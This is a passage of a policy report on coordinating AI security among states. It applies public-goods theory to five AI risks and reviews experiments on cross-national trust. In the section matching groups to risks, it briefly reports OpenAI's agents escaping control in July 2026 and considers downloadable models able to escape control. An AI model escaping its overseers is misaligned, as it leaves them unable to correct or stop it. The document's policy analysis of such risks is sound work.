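This section has so far assumed that each safeguard adds the same amount to everyone's safety. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that many shared benefits work differently. Some are "weakest-link" goods, for which only the smallest contribution counts, and others are "best-shot" goods, for which only the largest does.

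#### The least careful state

Suppose the safeguard is worth 20 to each state if all twenty adopt it, and nothing if even one does not. If all adopt it, each has a net gain of 16.5, as before, but a state that left would now lose that gain, so no state has a reason to free ride. If only the four strict states adopt it, each loses 3.5. A regional group is then useful only as a step towards including all twenty.

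Each state then wants to adopt only if it is confident that all the others will. Varian applies these ideas to computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding* and finds a range of stable outcomes, from no effort up to the most that the least motivated participant will accept. If participants act in turn and can see what the others did, they reach the best outcome in that range, so visible early commitments and verification should help. Varian also shows that when costs differ, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as it gains members, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a high cost of taking care.

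One remedy is to pay that member. If the safeguard cost one state 25, it would refuse, and no state would benefit. The other nineteen could cover its loss of 5 by giving about 0.26 each, and each would still gain more than 16. For weakest-link risks, helping a poor or badly governed country may therefore do more good than tightening the rules among careful ones.

Laboratory experiments fit this account fairly well. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot ones. But Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, found that cooperation on weakest-link goods suffers most when people don't know how much effort is enough. This is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows exactly how much security or testing would be enough.

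#### One strong contributor

A software patch or a good evaluation of a model needs to be produced only once. Suppose that producing it costs 3.5 and gives every state a benefit of 1. No state would pay for it alone, but four could share the cost at about 0.88 each and still gain slightly. All twenty states would then benefit, and a second patch for the same flaw would add nothing, so in this case a group of four achieves as much as a group of twenty could. A single state that valued the patch at more than 3.5 would pay for it alone.

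Britain's AISI is an existing example, since other governments can read its test results without building their own laboratories. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a larger international project that would pool computing power, engineers and access to models for safety research, which may otherwise lack funds because everyone benefits from it. But *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) warns that some safety work also advances what AI can do, so publishing it may spread dangerous abilities. Evaluations also protect people only if a developer or a government acts on them.

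#### Two states outside the group

Now suppose that only two of the twenty states build dangerous systems. If either adopts the safeguard, every state gains 10, but the adopter also loses 15 because the safeguard slows it down in a race. The other eighteen have nothing useful to adopt, so an agreement among them, however many join, would leave them as exposed as before.

Neither builder will adopt alone, since it would lose 5. If both adopt, each gains 5 and each of the eighteen bystanders gains 20. In Barrett's model two states can always sustain full cooperation, so the problem can be solved, but only if both builders take part.

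*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites Simon Chesterman's similar complaint that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it. But Blomquist and colleagues note that a great power may gain enough from safety to provide it alone, though uncoordinated decisions by several powers could still intensify the race. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies verification and shared protocols as suitable areas for the United States and China to research together.

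### Matching groups to the five AI risks

Frontier AI looks a lot like the case with two builders. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of total AI investment of $763 billion for the United States, $97 billion for China and $46 billion for France and Germany combined. Most regional bodies have no frontier developer among their members. But the five kinds of AI security risk don't all begin with developers, so the right group depends on the risk. The table matches risks to groups by inference from the theory, and real cases will fit less neatly.

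| Risk | Whose precautions matter most | Group that fits best | What a regional body can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Everyone who holds a copy of the model | Developers and the states that host them | Security rules for local data centres |
| Cyberattack | Software makers, network owners and police | Different groups for different tasks | Shared warnings and joint policing |
| Biological misuse | Developers, laboratories and suppliers everywhere | As many states as possible | Disease monitoring and vaccination |
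| Military accident | Armed forces that face each other | The rivals themselves | Hotlines and notice of exercises |
| Loss of control | Those who train and run the most capable models | The United States and China, for now | Conditions on access to its market |

A thief needs only one copy of a model, so the least secure holder sets the level of protection. This is a weakest-link problem among the few companies and data centres that hold frontier models, rather than among all states. Strict security would be worthwhile in a region that rents data centres to American or Chinese developers, while a region without frontier models has nothing to guard. The benefit might last only months, because open models have been catching up quickly.

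Defending against cyberattack involves several kinds of task. One capable team can find a flaw and write the patch for everybody. Installing the patch mainly protects whoever installs it, so a country gains by doing this well even if it acts alone. Catching attackers is closer to a weakest-link task, since they can rent servers wherever the police are least active. Neighbouring countries can help each other catch attackers, even if they can't keep out those from elsewhere.

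Varian also considers the case of a deliberate attacker. If defence costs little relative to what it protects, the defender does just enough to make the attacker give up. If the attacker has the better ratio of cost to reward, the defender has to defend itself as much as it can, and the attacker keeps attacking. AI that makes attacks cheaper could put more hospitals and small firms in that position, unless it cuts the cost of defence as well.

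Biological misuse in a single laboratory could release a pathogen that spreads worldwide. Preventing this depends partly on the developers of capable models, but also on laboratories and on companies that make DNA to order, which are in many more countries than the developers. Regional rules would therefore close only some of the gaps.

Defence against an outbreak suits regions better. Klepac, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, modelled fifteen identical countries whose travellers carry a disease across borders. Without sanctions, only a coalition of three was stable, because countries outside it caught fewer infections from its members without paying for the extra vaccination. Larger coalitions needed a way to deter free riding, such as limits on travel. The model assumes that vaccines give lasting immunity, which might not be true for an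 engineered pathogen.

Regional groups' clearest opportunity is to reduce the risk of military accidents, because two rivals can lower the danger between themselves without help from any frontier developer. Kerry and colleagues argue that guardrails on military AI depend on the United States and China, because no wider consensus is possible without them. That is plausible for a global standard, but it's too strong if it means that two smaller rivals must wait for those countries before setting up a hotline.

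The risk of loss of control currently comes mostly from the two builders. A regional agreement among other countries could not have stopped OpenAI's agents when they escaped in July 2026, though it could have helped those countries share warnings and protect their networks. If models able to escape control become available for anyone to download, the danger could begin in almost any country, and loss of control would become a weakest-link risk too.

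### Using market access to bind outside firms

A region without developers can still make demands of companies that want to sell there. In the original example, a state that leaves any group of five or more gains 2.5, because it saves 3.5 and loses 1. If the other members could withdraw trade worth more than 2.5 from a state that left, and would do so, all twenty states could stay together.

Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions against non-members with deterring free riding on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, explain that countries find it easier to sustain cooperation on trade than on a benefit everyone enjoys. They find that linking the two produces, at best, a coordination game, in which each country's choice depends on what it expects the others to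 do. Since sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, a threat to use very costly ones may not be credible.

A region can apply similar pressure to a foreign company by making testing or incident reports a condition of sale, and it doesn't need the consent of the company's home government. The company will comply if access to the market is worth more to it than the burden of complying. The EU's AI Act works partly this way. This leverage depends on how much the region spends, so ASEAN, despite its 700 million people, has less leverage over developers than a smaller but richer market would. The region also has to act as a single market, or companies will negotiate with its members one by one.

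Setting conditions on market access is the most promising way for a region to influence a danger that starts elsewhere, but it mainly affects products. A company can lose control of a model during testing, before selling it, and the conditions don't bind anyone who steals a model. A developer may also keep its best model out of the region, or sell a more restricted version only there, which makes local customers safer but leaves the global danger much the same. Oye notes that a country can open its market to one partner and close it to others, whereas a single supplier can defeat an embargo. A region can likewise decide what companies sell to its own people, but can't by itself keep a dangerous system from everyone else.

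### One central institution or many

Much of the debate about global AI governance concerns whether one institution should lead it. In 2020 the researchers Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp argued that a central body could have more political power and avoid duplicated work, but might be slow and brittle, and would struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership. They warned that locking in a bad design could be worse than fragmentation. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has since described a set of overlapping institutions as more likely than a single lead institution.

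Kerry and colleagues go further and defend the overlap. They think AI changes too quickly for any single body to keep up, whereas a network of governments, standards organisations and experts can try several approaches at once and continue with the others if one fails. They compare this to the internet, which has no central governing body, but admit that it has also spread harmful content and that engineers had to add security afterwards. They expect like-minded alliances to achieve the deepest cooperation.

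Critics of fragmentation worry about gaps and exclusion. Zhong, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Global AI Governance*, argue that incompatible national rules let companies exploit the differences, and call for a unified framework. Their study relies on a panel of three experts, so it is better evidence that specialists worry about this than that companies do it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) objects to rules made by "small cliques", which it associates with export controls and technological blockades.

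Both sides are right about some of the risks. Overlap helps with evaluations and patches, because several teams can try and everyone can use the best result. It helps much less against biological misuse, where an attacker can exploit a failed experiment in governance in a single country. Natorski cites a survey of 47 proposals for international AI institutions, whose functions range from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions. There is little reason to use the same structure for all of those functions.

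### Whether regional rules lead to global ones

A successful regional group can make outsiders less willing to join. In the original example, an outsider gets 4 once four states have adopted the safeguard, but would get only 1.5 as the fifth member. An exclusive group may also provoke a reaction. Oye recalls that when countries formed closed trading zones in the 1930s, Britain turned to preferential trade with its empire and tried to undermine other countries' deals, while the United States made new agreements to open export markets. Keohane notes that an arrangement can please all its members and still leave the world worse off.

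Regional work could also spread by making safeguards cheaper. If the pioneers' tests and methods lowered the cost in the example to less than 1, every state would adopt the safeguard out of self-interest and no treaty would be necessary. But smaller savings can reduce the total gain in this simple model. At a cost of 1.5, adoption is worthwhile for a group of just two states, so the stable group shrinks from four to two and the total gain falls from 66 to 37.

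For weakest-link risks, existing members have an incentive to expand the group because each new member leaves fewer gaps. They also have good reason to pay the last holdouts to join. But a regional regime can grow only if newcomers can meet its terms. Shared definitions of an incident or a common testing threshold would make that easier, whereas rules written to protect local companies would give those companies a reason to keep others out.

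## Theory on how cultural ties could create trust

In Barrett's model, states free ride even when they trust each other completely. Distrust can cause a separate problem, in which two governments pass up a bargain that would benefit both, because each fears the other will cheat. Premise three is that cultural ties reduce this fear. They could do so in at least four ways, which lead to different predictions about which countries will cooperate.

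Suppose two neighbouring countries consider sharing confidential warnings about flaws in their computer networks. If both honour the agreement, each gains 4. If one misuses the warnings to spy or attack, the other loses 6. Let *p* be the chance that the partner honours the agreement. Sharing is worthwhile if 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) is greater than zero, so *p* must be above 60%.

### Four routes from culture to cooperation

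A common language makes bargaining easier. If translation and repeated clarification lower a government's payoff from an agreement by 1, it has to be more than 70% sure that its partner is trustworthy, instead of 60%. A shared language removes that loss, so the two sides need less trust to agree, but it doesn't make either of them more trustworthy. Rivals whose officials all speak good English would get the same benefit.

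Shared customs make signals easier to read. A diplomat who knows how a neighbour's officials phrase a refusal is less likely to mistake it for a threat. This makes the estimate of *p* more accurate but not necessarily higher, since someone who understands a dishonest neighbour well will trust it less.

Shared identity makes a government care about its partner's losses. Suppose a government would gain 5 by cheating on a bargain and 4 by keeping it, but cheating would leave its partner 10 worse off. A government that cares only about itself will cheat, but one that gives its partner's losses more than a tenth of the weight it gives its own will keep the bargain. Hemmer and Katzenstein's *Why is There No NATO in Asia?* cites psychological studies in which people tended to maximise the total when dividing gains within their own group but tried to come out ahead when dealing with outsiders, even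 when the groups were arbitrary. Shared identity is also the only one of these routes that would reduce free riding.

When many traders, students and scientists move between two countries, news of a broken promise spreads, and whoever broke it loses other business. In the example, a partner that expects to lose more than 1 this way keeps the bargain. Strictly speaking, this isn't trust, because the partner is only avoiding that loss.

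| Route | Where cooperation should be easier | Where the advantage should disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Common language | Between any countries whose officials share a working language, including rivals | Once both sides have good interpreters |
| Shared customs | In a crisis, when a government has to interpret an ambiguous move quickly | When inspectors or sensors show what happened |
| Shared identity | Within the group, even in one-off or anonymous dealings | When people stop seeing themselves as one group |
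| Dense contact | Between countries with a lot of trade and travel, whatever their language or religion | When cheating is secret or the partners will not meet again |

Closeness could also do harm. In a model by the economists Enrico Spolaore and Romain Wacziarg, related populations tend to want the same things and so have more to fight over.

### Security communities

The political scientist Karl Deutsch developed the best-known theory of trust between nations. In 1957 he and his colleagues published a study of how countries around the North Atlantic had stopped fighting one another. They defined a security community as a group of people so integrated that they have a "real assurance" of settling disputes without physical fighting. Members of an "amalgamated" community, such as the United States, have merged under one government. Members of a "pluralistic" community remain independent but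 have compatible values, respond to each other's needs and share what Deutsch called a "we-feeling".

Deutsch thought that communication produced this feeling. Trade, migration, tourism and student exchanges would bring both leaders and ordinary people into contact, and in time they would see themselves as one group. He therefore counted transactions, and if those between societies grew faster than those within them, he took it as a sign that a community was forming.

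*Security Communities* (Adler and Barnett, 1998) revived Deutsch's theory but objected to counting transactions, because the number doesn't show how people interpret them and contact can create enemies as well as friends. After proposing the theory, Deutsch himself had concluded that European integration had effectively stopped by 1958, the year the European Economic Community began work.

Their own version has three stages. First, something pushes states together, such as a common threat, a new technology or the hope of gains from trade. Cultural similarity is only one possible trigger. Second, powerful states, shared ideas, organisations and repeated dealings change how the governments see each other. Third, trust and a collective identity develop, though the identity needs at least a little trust before it can form. In the early years the partners set up organisations to check on one another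 because they don't yet trust each other.

Trust eventually changes what countries see as a threat. France left NATO's joint command in the 1960s and kept its own nuclear weapons, but its allies did not feel less safe. Those allies worried a great deal about possible Iraqi or Iranian nuclear weapons.

This theory gives regionalists only limited support. Adler and Barnett count Australia in a Western security community whose core is thousands of miles away, so members need not be neighbours. Arab nationalists proposed several organisations to turn a shared language and history into a political community, without success. Adler and Barnett find that realism, which explains states' behaviour by power and self-interest, fits the Gulf Arab states better than the idea of a community does. The realist Stephen Walt adds that loyalties can shift quickly and that family quarrels are often especially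 bitter.

The theory of security communities is hard to test. If two countries with close ties go to war, a defender of the theory can say that their community had not yet matured. A better test is whether the members' armed forces prepare to fight each other, because this can show a lack of trust before any war begins.

### Identity and the missing Asian NATO

The United States built different kinds of alliances in Europe and Asia after the Second World War. NATO's founders agreed in 1949 to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all, and later created a joint command. Members of the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO), founded in 1954, made a weaker promise and had no joint command. The United States preferred to deal with its Asian allies one at a time.

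Hemmer and Katzenstein attribute part of the difference to identity. American officials saw Western Europeans as members of their own community who could be trusted to share power in an alliance, but they saw Asians as alien and often as inferior. For example, a State Department memo warned that an exclusively Western pact in Asia would imply that Americans regarded Asians as inferiors, "because that is indeed our attitude".

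But the Atlantic identity was partly a recent invention. State Department officials hardly ever spoke of a North Atlantic region before March 1948. Ernest Bevin, Britain's foreign secretary, promoted the idea because Americans would join an "Atlantic" alliance more readily than a "European" one. A year later the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, traced NATO back through at least 350 years of history. Leaders can evidently use culture to win support for an alliance they already want, which makes it harder to tell whether culture caused the alliance.

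Realists reply that differences in threat and capability explain the same facts. Western Europe faced a possible Soviet invasion, whereas Southeast Asia mainly faced separate insurgencies. European countries also had more to contribute to a common defence than Southeast Asian ones, and a superpower can get better terms from weak allies by negotiating with each alone.

Hemmer and Katzenstein answer that the United States was far stronger than either group in the late 1940s. It also ran the Marshall Plan, its aid programme for Europe, multilaterally while it still saw the Soviet threat there as internal subversion. The Korean War then began with a cross-border attack in Asia, but it led to a military build-up in NATO and no equivalent in Asia.

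These answers weaken the argument from threat more than the argument from capability. American officials expected Europe to recover its strength. Hemmer and Katzenstein think a sense of kinship encouraged this expectation, but it was also reasonable because these countries had been industrial powers before the war. Strategy clearly outweighed identity in some cases. Portugal joined NATO despite being a dictatorship because it held the Azores, and Italy joined despite having no Atlantic coast.

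Latin America is another difficulty for the identity explanation. The United States signed a collective defence treaty with Latin American countries in 1947, although its officials did not generally see them as equals either. But the treaty created no joint command like NATO's, so identity may still help explain how much power the United States was willing to share. Hemmer and Katzenstein reject identity as a complete explanation and say that the evidence on the sources of identity supports only cautious inferences. Hatch (2022) also combines cultural identity with political power.

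Other explanations focus on what the allies wanted. Acharya (2005), in *Why Is There No NATO in Asia?*, attributes the absence of an Asian NATO to a norm against collective defence that developed within Asia. This is hard to reconcile with the finding, in Hemmer and Katzenstein's earlier paper of the same title, that many prospective members wanted something like NATO. *‘We need allies and collective security’* proposes that allies bound themselves by promising to defend one another, which reassured the United States that they were serious about resisting aggression.

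Even if identity did matter, it brought together countries on opposite sides of an ocean and left others out. That is a better argument for coalitions of culturally similar countries, wherever they are, than for regional bodies.

### How strangers can come to trust each other

Premise three puts trust before cooperation, but cooperation may come first. Governments might begin with a small bargain out of self-interest, see that their partner keeps it, and then risk a larger one. If so, when a study finds more cooperation between countries that trust each other, the trust may be a result of the cooperation rather than its cause.

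The political scientist Andrew Kydd has modelled how governments can speed this up with costly signals, which are gestures that a trustworthy government would be willing to make but an untrustworthy one would usually avoid because it would lose too much. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance its partner is trustworthy, which is too low for the bargain about network flaws. The partner then opens a sensitive laboratory to foreign visitors. If a trustworthy government would do this 90% of the time and an untrustworthy one 30% of the time, the first government should raise its estimate to 75%, which is high enough to make the bargain worthwhile.

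In Kydd's theory, a gesture builds trust if a trustworthy government would make it and an untrustworthy one would not. Friendly speeches don't work because either kind of government could make them, and a gesture that is too dangerous doesn't work because even a trustworthy government would refuse. Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev accepted unequal cuts in missiles and announced large troop withdrawals from Eastern Europe. Americans did not need to share a culture with the Soviet Union to see that these steps were real sacrifices.

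Verification also reduces the need for trust by limiting the damage from cheating. If inspectors caught cheating early enough to cut the loss from 6 to 1, a government would need to be only a little more than 20% sure that its partner would cooperate. Argentina and Brazil, for example, agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities after decades of rivalry.

### What rivals can do together on AI safety

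*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* considers how much countries like the United States and China could cooperate when they have little trust in each other. Joint research on AI safety could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give the rival a chance to plant something harmful. These risks depend heavily on the kind of research.

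Shared protocols are among the safest projects, because both sides mostly write down what they already know. A common definition of an AI incident would be immediately useful for the new channel between the United States and China. Verification research also looks fairly safe if the tools only confirm what a developer has already declared, such as how much computing power it used to train a model.

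The paper compares this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory. The sensors had a fixed resolution, and the country below could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. These rules limited what each side could learn, but the United States still left the treaty in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021.

Sometimes it even makes sense to give a rival safety technology without asking for anything in return. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries stood to gain from a lower risk of accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

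Joint tests of dangerous abilities require more trust. To measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, testers may have to share techniques for bringing out its full abilities, or details of the networks it might attack. The American and British safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together in 2024, but their governments are close allies. If cultural ties create trust, they should help most with sensitive work like this.

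Verification can't yet fully replace trust between partners on AI. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count its chips might also learn how to break into it. A partner could hide a flaw in a jointly written verification tool and use that flaw to fake compliance, though open code and rewards for finding flaws would make this harder. According to the paper, methods for proving that a language model meets a safety specification were severely underdeveloped as of 2025.

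### Misunderstanding as a removable barrier

Some distrust between China and the West may come from simple mistakes. In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) argue that people underestimate how much cross-cultural mistrust comes from misunderstanding, rather than from deep differences in values. One of their examples is China's 2017 AI plan. On their reading, China aimed to become "a primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030, but some English versions used the phrase "the world's primary" centre. Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google's parent company, then told an audience that the Chinese government had said it would dominate the AI industries.

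Gabbott notes in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* that the milder reading comes from Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat. She is not a neutral source, but participants in a 2019 workshop of British and East Asian scholars gave the same translation.

Such mistakes are easy to make because few Western researchers read Chinese, although Chinese researchers usually read English. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also report that widely repeated American figures for China's public spending on AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten. Chinese observers make mistakes too, such as treating American views on privacy as those of the whole West.

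Some differences in values are real, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue that countries can support the same rule for different reasons. For example, Buddhist and Western thinkers have defended similar human rights using quite different ideas about the individual. Such agreement seems especially plausible for AI security, since governments don't have to agree about privacy or democracy to oppose helping terrorists make a biological weapon. The paper recommends better translations of important documents, conferences that move between continents, and exchanges for young researchers.

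The argument has a significant gap because ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues give examples of misunderstanding but do not measure how much distrust it causes, and they leave the effects of power politics to later research. Learning more about another country can also confirm suspicions. Gabbott points out that Beijing's AI principles endorse privacy and dignity while China uses AI surveillance against minorities. Some people may benefit from misunderstanding. ÓhÉigeartaigh told Gabbott he was concerned that talk of staying ahead of China served to justify developing AI too fast. More accurate translation would not remove the incentive to use such talk.

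If misunderstanding is nevertheless a large part of the problem, cultural distance is an obstacle that governments can reduce. Neighbours with a common language would start with an advantage, but other countries could get much of the same benefit by paying for translators, exchanges and regular meetings. A shared identity is harder to create deliberately, although Bevin's North Atlantic shows that one can sometimes take hold within a year.

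## Experiments and surveys on trust between nations

If a shared identity makes people care about each other's losses, it should change how they treat a stranger even in a single anonymous encounter. Researchers can test this by pairing people from different countries in games involving money. They can also use surveys to measure how much people trust particular nations.

### A cooperation game in 42 nations

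Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) recruited 18,411 people through online panels for *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*. Each person made twelve decisions in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players earn the most in total if both cooperate, but each earns more individually by not cooperating. For every decision, players received 10 units, each worth two and a half minutes' pay at their country's average wage, and chose how many to give to a new partner, who had the same choice. The researchers doubled every gift.

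Each player ends with 10 units if both keep everything, and with 20 if both give everything. If one gives everything and the other gives nothing, the giver ends with nothing and the partner with 30. Players lose every unit they give, whatever the partner does, so a player who cared only about money would keep all 10 even if they were certain the partner would be generous. The game therefore measures a mixture of trust and concern for the partner.

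Four of the twelve partners were compatriots, four came from a named foreign country, and four were strangers of unknown nationality. On average, players gave away about 41% of their units. They gave more to compatriots than to the others, but the effect was fairly small, at about 0.22 standard deviations. The difference was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 nations and was in the same direction in the other three. Players also expected compatriots to give more.

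For half of the decisions, players knew that a website would publish their choice under a pseudonym. Knowing this made them more generous to everyone, but they favoured compatriots just as much when their choices stayed private, so reputation wasn't their only reason for favouring them. Most players made decisions about imaginary money. In Brazil, India and Poland, the researchers paid some players real money, and the results hardly changed.

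Romano and colleagues found no relationship between the cultural distance between two nations and the difference in how strongly each favoured its own people (*b* = −0.022, *p* = 0.70). The fitted line was almost flat, and chance could easily explain its slight slope. Japan and Sweden, for example, have nearly the same score for favouritism (0.16 and 0.15). The highest and lowest scores both belong to Spanish-speaking countries in South America, Venezuela (0.44) and Peru (0.05).

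This result is about how much Swedes favour Swedes and Japanese people favour Japanese people. It doesn't show whether a Swede would give more to a German than to a Kenyan, which is what matters for premise three.

Another result is more useful to regionalists. The greater the cultural distance between two nations, the more they differed in how much people gave overall (*b* = 0.59, *p* < 0.001). Someone who expects foreigners to behave like people at home should therefore be more accurate about a culturally close partner. This fits the idea that shared customs make a government's estimate of its partner more accurate, though not necessarily more favorable.

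The preference for compatriots is a problem for regional agreements as well as global ones, because people from different countries in a region are still foreigners to each other. The preference may also vary more than Romano and colleagues suggest. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* found that people favoured their own group in every country, but the strength of this favouritism differed substantially.

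*Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (2017) used a trust game, in which one player gives another money, which then grows, and relies on them to return some of it. This is closer to trust as premise three defines it, because the second player can profit by betraying the first. Players again favored compatriots, but in every society they also cooperated more when their reputation was at stake. Partners from any culture therefore seem more reliable when they know that others are watching.

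### Whether people favour culturally close foreigners

The psychologists Angela Dorrough and Andreas Glöckner have co-written four studies that bear on this question, and the results conflict. In the largest, *Cross-national social preferences across 25 nations*, Clemens, Orifici and colleagues had 6,182 people divide real money between themselves and strangers from each of the 25 nations. They used these choices to measure how much weight each person gave to the stranger's payoff. People gave more weight to the payoffs of strangers from culturally similar nations, and less when the two nations were in conflict or when they believed the nations were. People from wealthy nations were especially generous to those from poorer ones.

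An earlier study of 2,889 people in ten nations, *Similarity Predicts Cross-National Social Preferences* by Froehlich, Dorrough and colleagues, used the same method. It found that Germans had an average angle of 29 degrees towards Swedes, which counts as prosocial, but 20 degrees towards Americans, which counts as individualistic. About 9% of the Germans would lose some money to make an American lose more, compared with 2% who would do this to a Swede.

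Whether culture explained such differences depended on how the researchers measured it. Cultural distance based on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, predicted generosity, but national scores on psychologist Geert Hofstede's six values, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy, did not. The best predictor was whether participants' stereotypes of another nation resembled their stereotypes of their own, especially on friendliness. Holding similar stereotypes of two nations is quite different from those nations sharing a language, religion or history, so the finding supports premise three less than the paper's title might suggest.

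The effects were also small. The two measures that had an effect each explained only about 1% of the variation left after the researchers accounted for other factors, such as a person's general generosity. People were slightly less generous to physically distant nations, a separate effect of similar or smaller size. This is modest evidence that being in the same region matters in itself.

In *Cross-national in-group favoritism in prosocial behavior* (Fiedler, Hellmann and colleagues, 2018), 915 people in Chile, Peru, Colombia, Venezuela and the United States divided 100 points, worth about a dollar, between themselves and a stranger. Latin Americans gave compatriots 11 to 14 points more than they gave foreigners, while Americans gave compatriots only about 3 points more. Participants gave less to foreigners from culturally closer countries, as measured by Hofstede's scores, but this effect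 was weak and lost statistical significance in one of the analyses.

Fiedler and colleagues suggest that similar neighbours may be rivals that compete for resources and over the origins of what they share. Peru and Chile, for example, dispute the origin of pisco, a grape brandy that both claim as a national drink. The researchers also tried to evoke a shared Latin American identity by including a partner from the United States for half of the Latin American players. This didn't make those players feel closer to other Latin Americans or give them more. A brief cue is a weak test of identity, but the result suggests that a shared language and colonial history aren't enough to make people act as one group.

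How close players felt to the other nation did matter. Those with more personal contact, such as travel or friends there, tended to feel closer, though they may have sought out the contact because they already liked the country.

According to Froehlich and colleagues, Dorrough and Glöckner's *Multinational investigation of cross-societal cooperation* (2016) found that people were less willing to cooperate beyond what their expectations implied when the partner's nation was culturally similar. It also found no effect of physical distance.

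The two studies with more nations deserve more weight, especially since Fiedler and colleagues chose countries with much in common and acknowledge that critics question the validity of Hofstede's scores. People are probably a little more generous to culturally close foreigners, but rivalry can cancel or reverse the effect. Generosity also differs from trust. Someone who simply divides money with a stranger runs no risk of betrayal, so these tasks mainly test whether cultural ties make people care about each other. Culture could reduce free riding in this way, but the evidence suggests that the effect is weak.

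### How well people judge foreigners

Dorrough and Glöckner paired people from Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States in a single round of a prisoner's dilemma in which players knew only each other's nationality. Players' expectations of their partner had the strongest influence on whether they cooperated. People in different countries had similar expectations, but these were wrong and even correlated negatively with how people behaved.

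*Clichés about nations govern our actions*, the Max Planck Society's account of its own study, reports that many players expected the Japanese to be very cooperative. The Japanese cooperated less than others expected, probably because they expected little from their partners. Players had low expectations of Israelis, who were quite willing to share. The study covers only six nations, but it shows that a nation's widespread reputation can be a poor guide to how its people behave. A government that chose its partners by such reputations could easily trust the wrong ones.

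*Homo cooperans* (2026) covers 101,123 people in 125 countries. About two-thirds of them cooperated in a two-player game with real money. Their beliefs about whether others would cooperate significantly affected their choices, as did their own preferences and their sense of what people ought to do.

*An experimental study of intra- and international cooperation* tested students from two rival powers, 306 at Wuhan University in China and 321 at Chapman University in the United States. Each student was paired with a partner from either their own country or the other one. If both cooperated, each earned 8 tokens, and if neither did, each earned 4. If only one cooperated, that student earned 2 and the other earned 12.

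Neither the Chinese nor the American students cooperated significantly less with foreign partners, and after the researchers adjusted for other factors, students cooperated more with them. The Chinese students estimated American cooperation accurately, while the Americans overestimated Chinese cooperation. Students with a better opinion of the other country cooperated more with its students. These opinions can change quickly, since the Chinese students surveyed in March 2022 thought less of the United States than those surveyed in December 2020. University students aren't typical of either population, but the result makes it hard to argue that people from culturally distant rival countries can't cooperate.

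*The nasty neighbor effect in humans* (Romano, Gross and De Dreu, 2024) reports experiments in which players could spend money to take another player's resources or protect their own. Across 51 nations, players spent more against compatriots than against foreigners, although people usually trust compatriots more. The effect appeared when people thought resources within their group were scarce. The experiments compared compatriots with foreigners rather than similar nations with dissimilar ones, so the finding doesn't apply directly to neighbouring states, though some studies of war suggest a similar pattern between culturally close states.

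In an earlier study of 12,863 people, *Conflict misperceptions between citizens and foreigners across the globe* (2022), the same researchers ran contests between citizens and foreigners. They found that people misjudged how competitive foreigners would be, and so competed either too much or too little. Differences in cultural values explained little of the variation in how hard people competed. If this also held for governments, cultural similarity would do little to prevent an arms race based on mistaken fears, and better information about the rival would help more.

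### People who identify with humanity

People's sense of identity could also extend beyond their nation or region to all of humanity. In *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2023) studied 11,063 people in China, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and the United States. They sorted participants into groups with high, medium and low "global consciousness", using questionnaires about identification with all humanity, respect for other cultures and willingness to learn from them.

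In a prisoner's dilemma with about a dollar at stake, people in the high group gave 56% of their money to a foreign partner, compared with 45% in the low group. They also gave more to compatriots (59% against 51%). The gap between giving to compatriots and to foreigners was 6 percentage points in the low group and less than 3 in the high group. People in the high group also gave more to a foreign environmental charity.

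Another game resembled the problem of global public goods more closely. Twelve players each had ten points, which they could keep or put into a local account or a world account. The researchers doubled the points in the local account and shared them among the players from that society. They tripled the points in the world account and shared them among all twelve players, so each point produced three points in total but returned only a quarter of a point to the giver. People who had scored high in global consciousness on questionnaires months earlier gave more to the world account and kept less for themselves.

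Global consciousness was also a weak predictor, explaining less than 3% of the variation in gifts to foreigners and less than 1% of the variation in favouritism. The study compared people who already differed in this outlook, so it doesn't show that governments could increase cooperation by promoting it. But it does weaken the assumption that concern for foreigners must come from a common culture. In the 42-nation study, favouritism also varied far more among people within a nation than between nations, so the individuals who represent a country may matter more than the country itself.

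### Surveys of trust between European peoples

The best-known evidence that cultural ties raise trust comes from surveys. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2009), in *Cultural Biases in Economic Exchange?*, used data on how much citizens of European countries trust each other's citizens, on a scale from 1 (no trust at all) to 4 (a lot of trust). Marketplace's *Trust thy neighbor* (2012) summarised the table of averages as showing that almost everyone trusts Swedes a good deal and has little trust in Italians.

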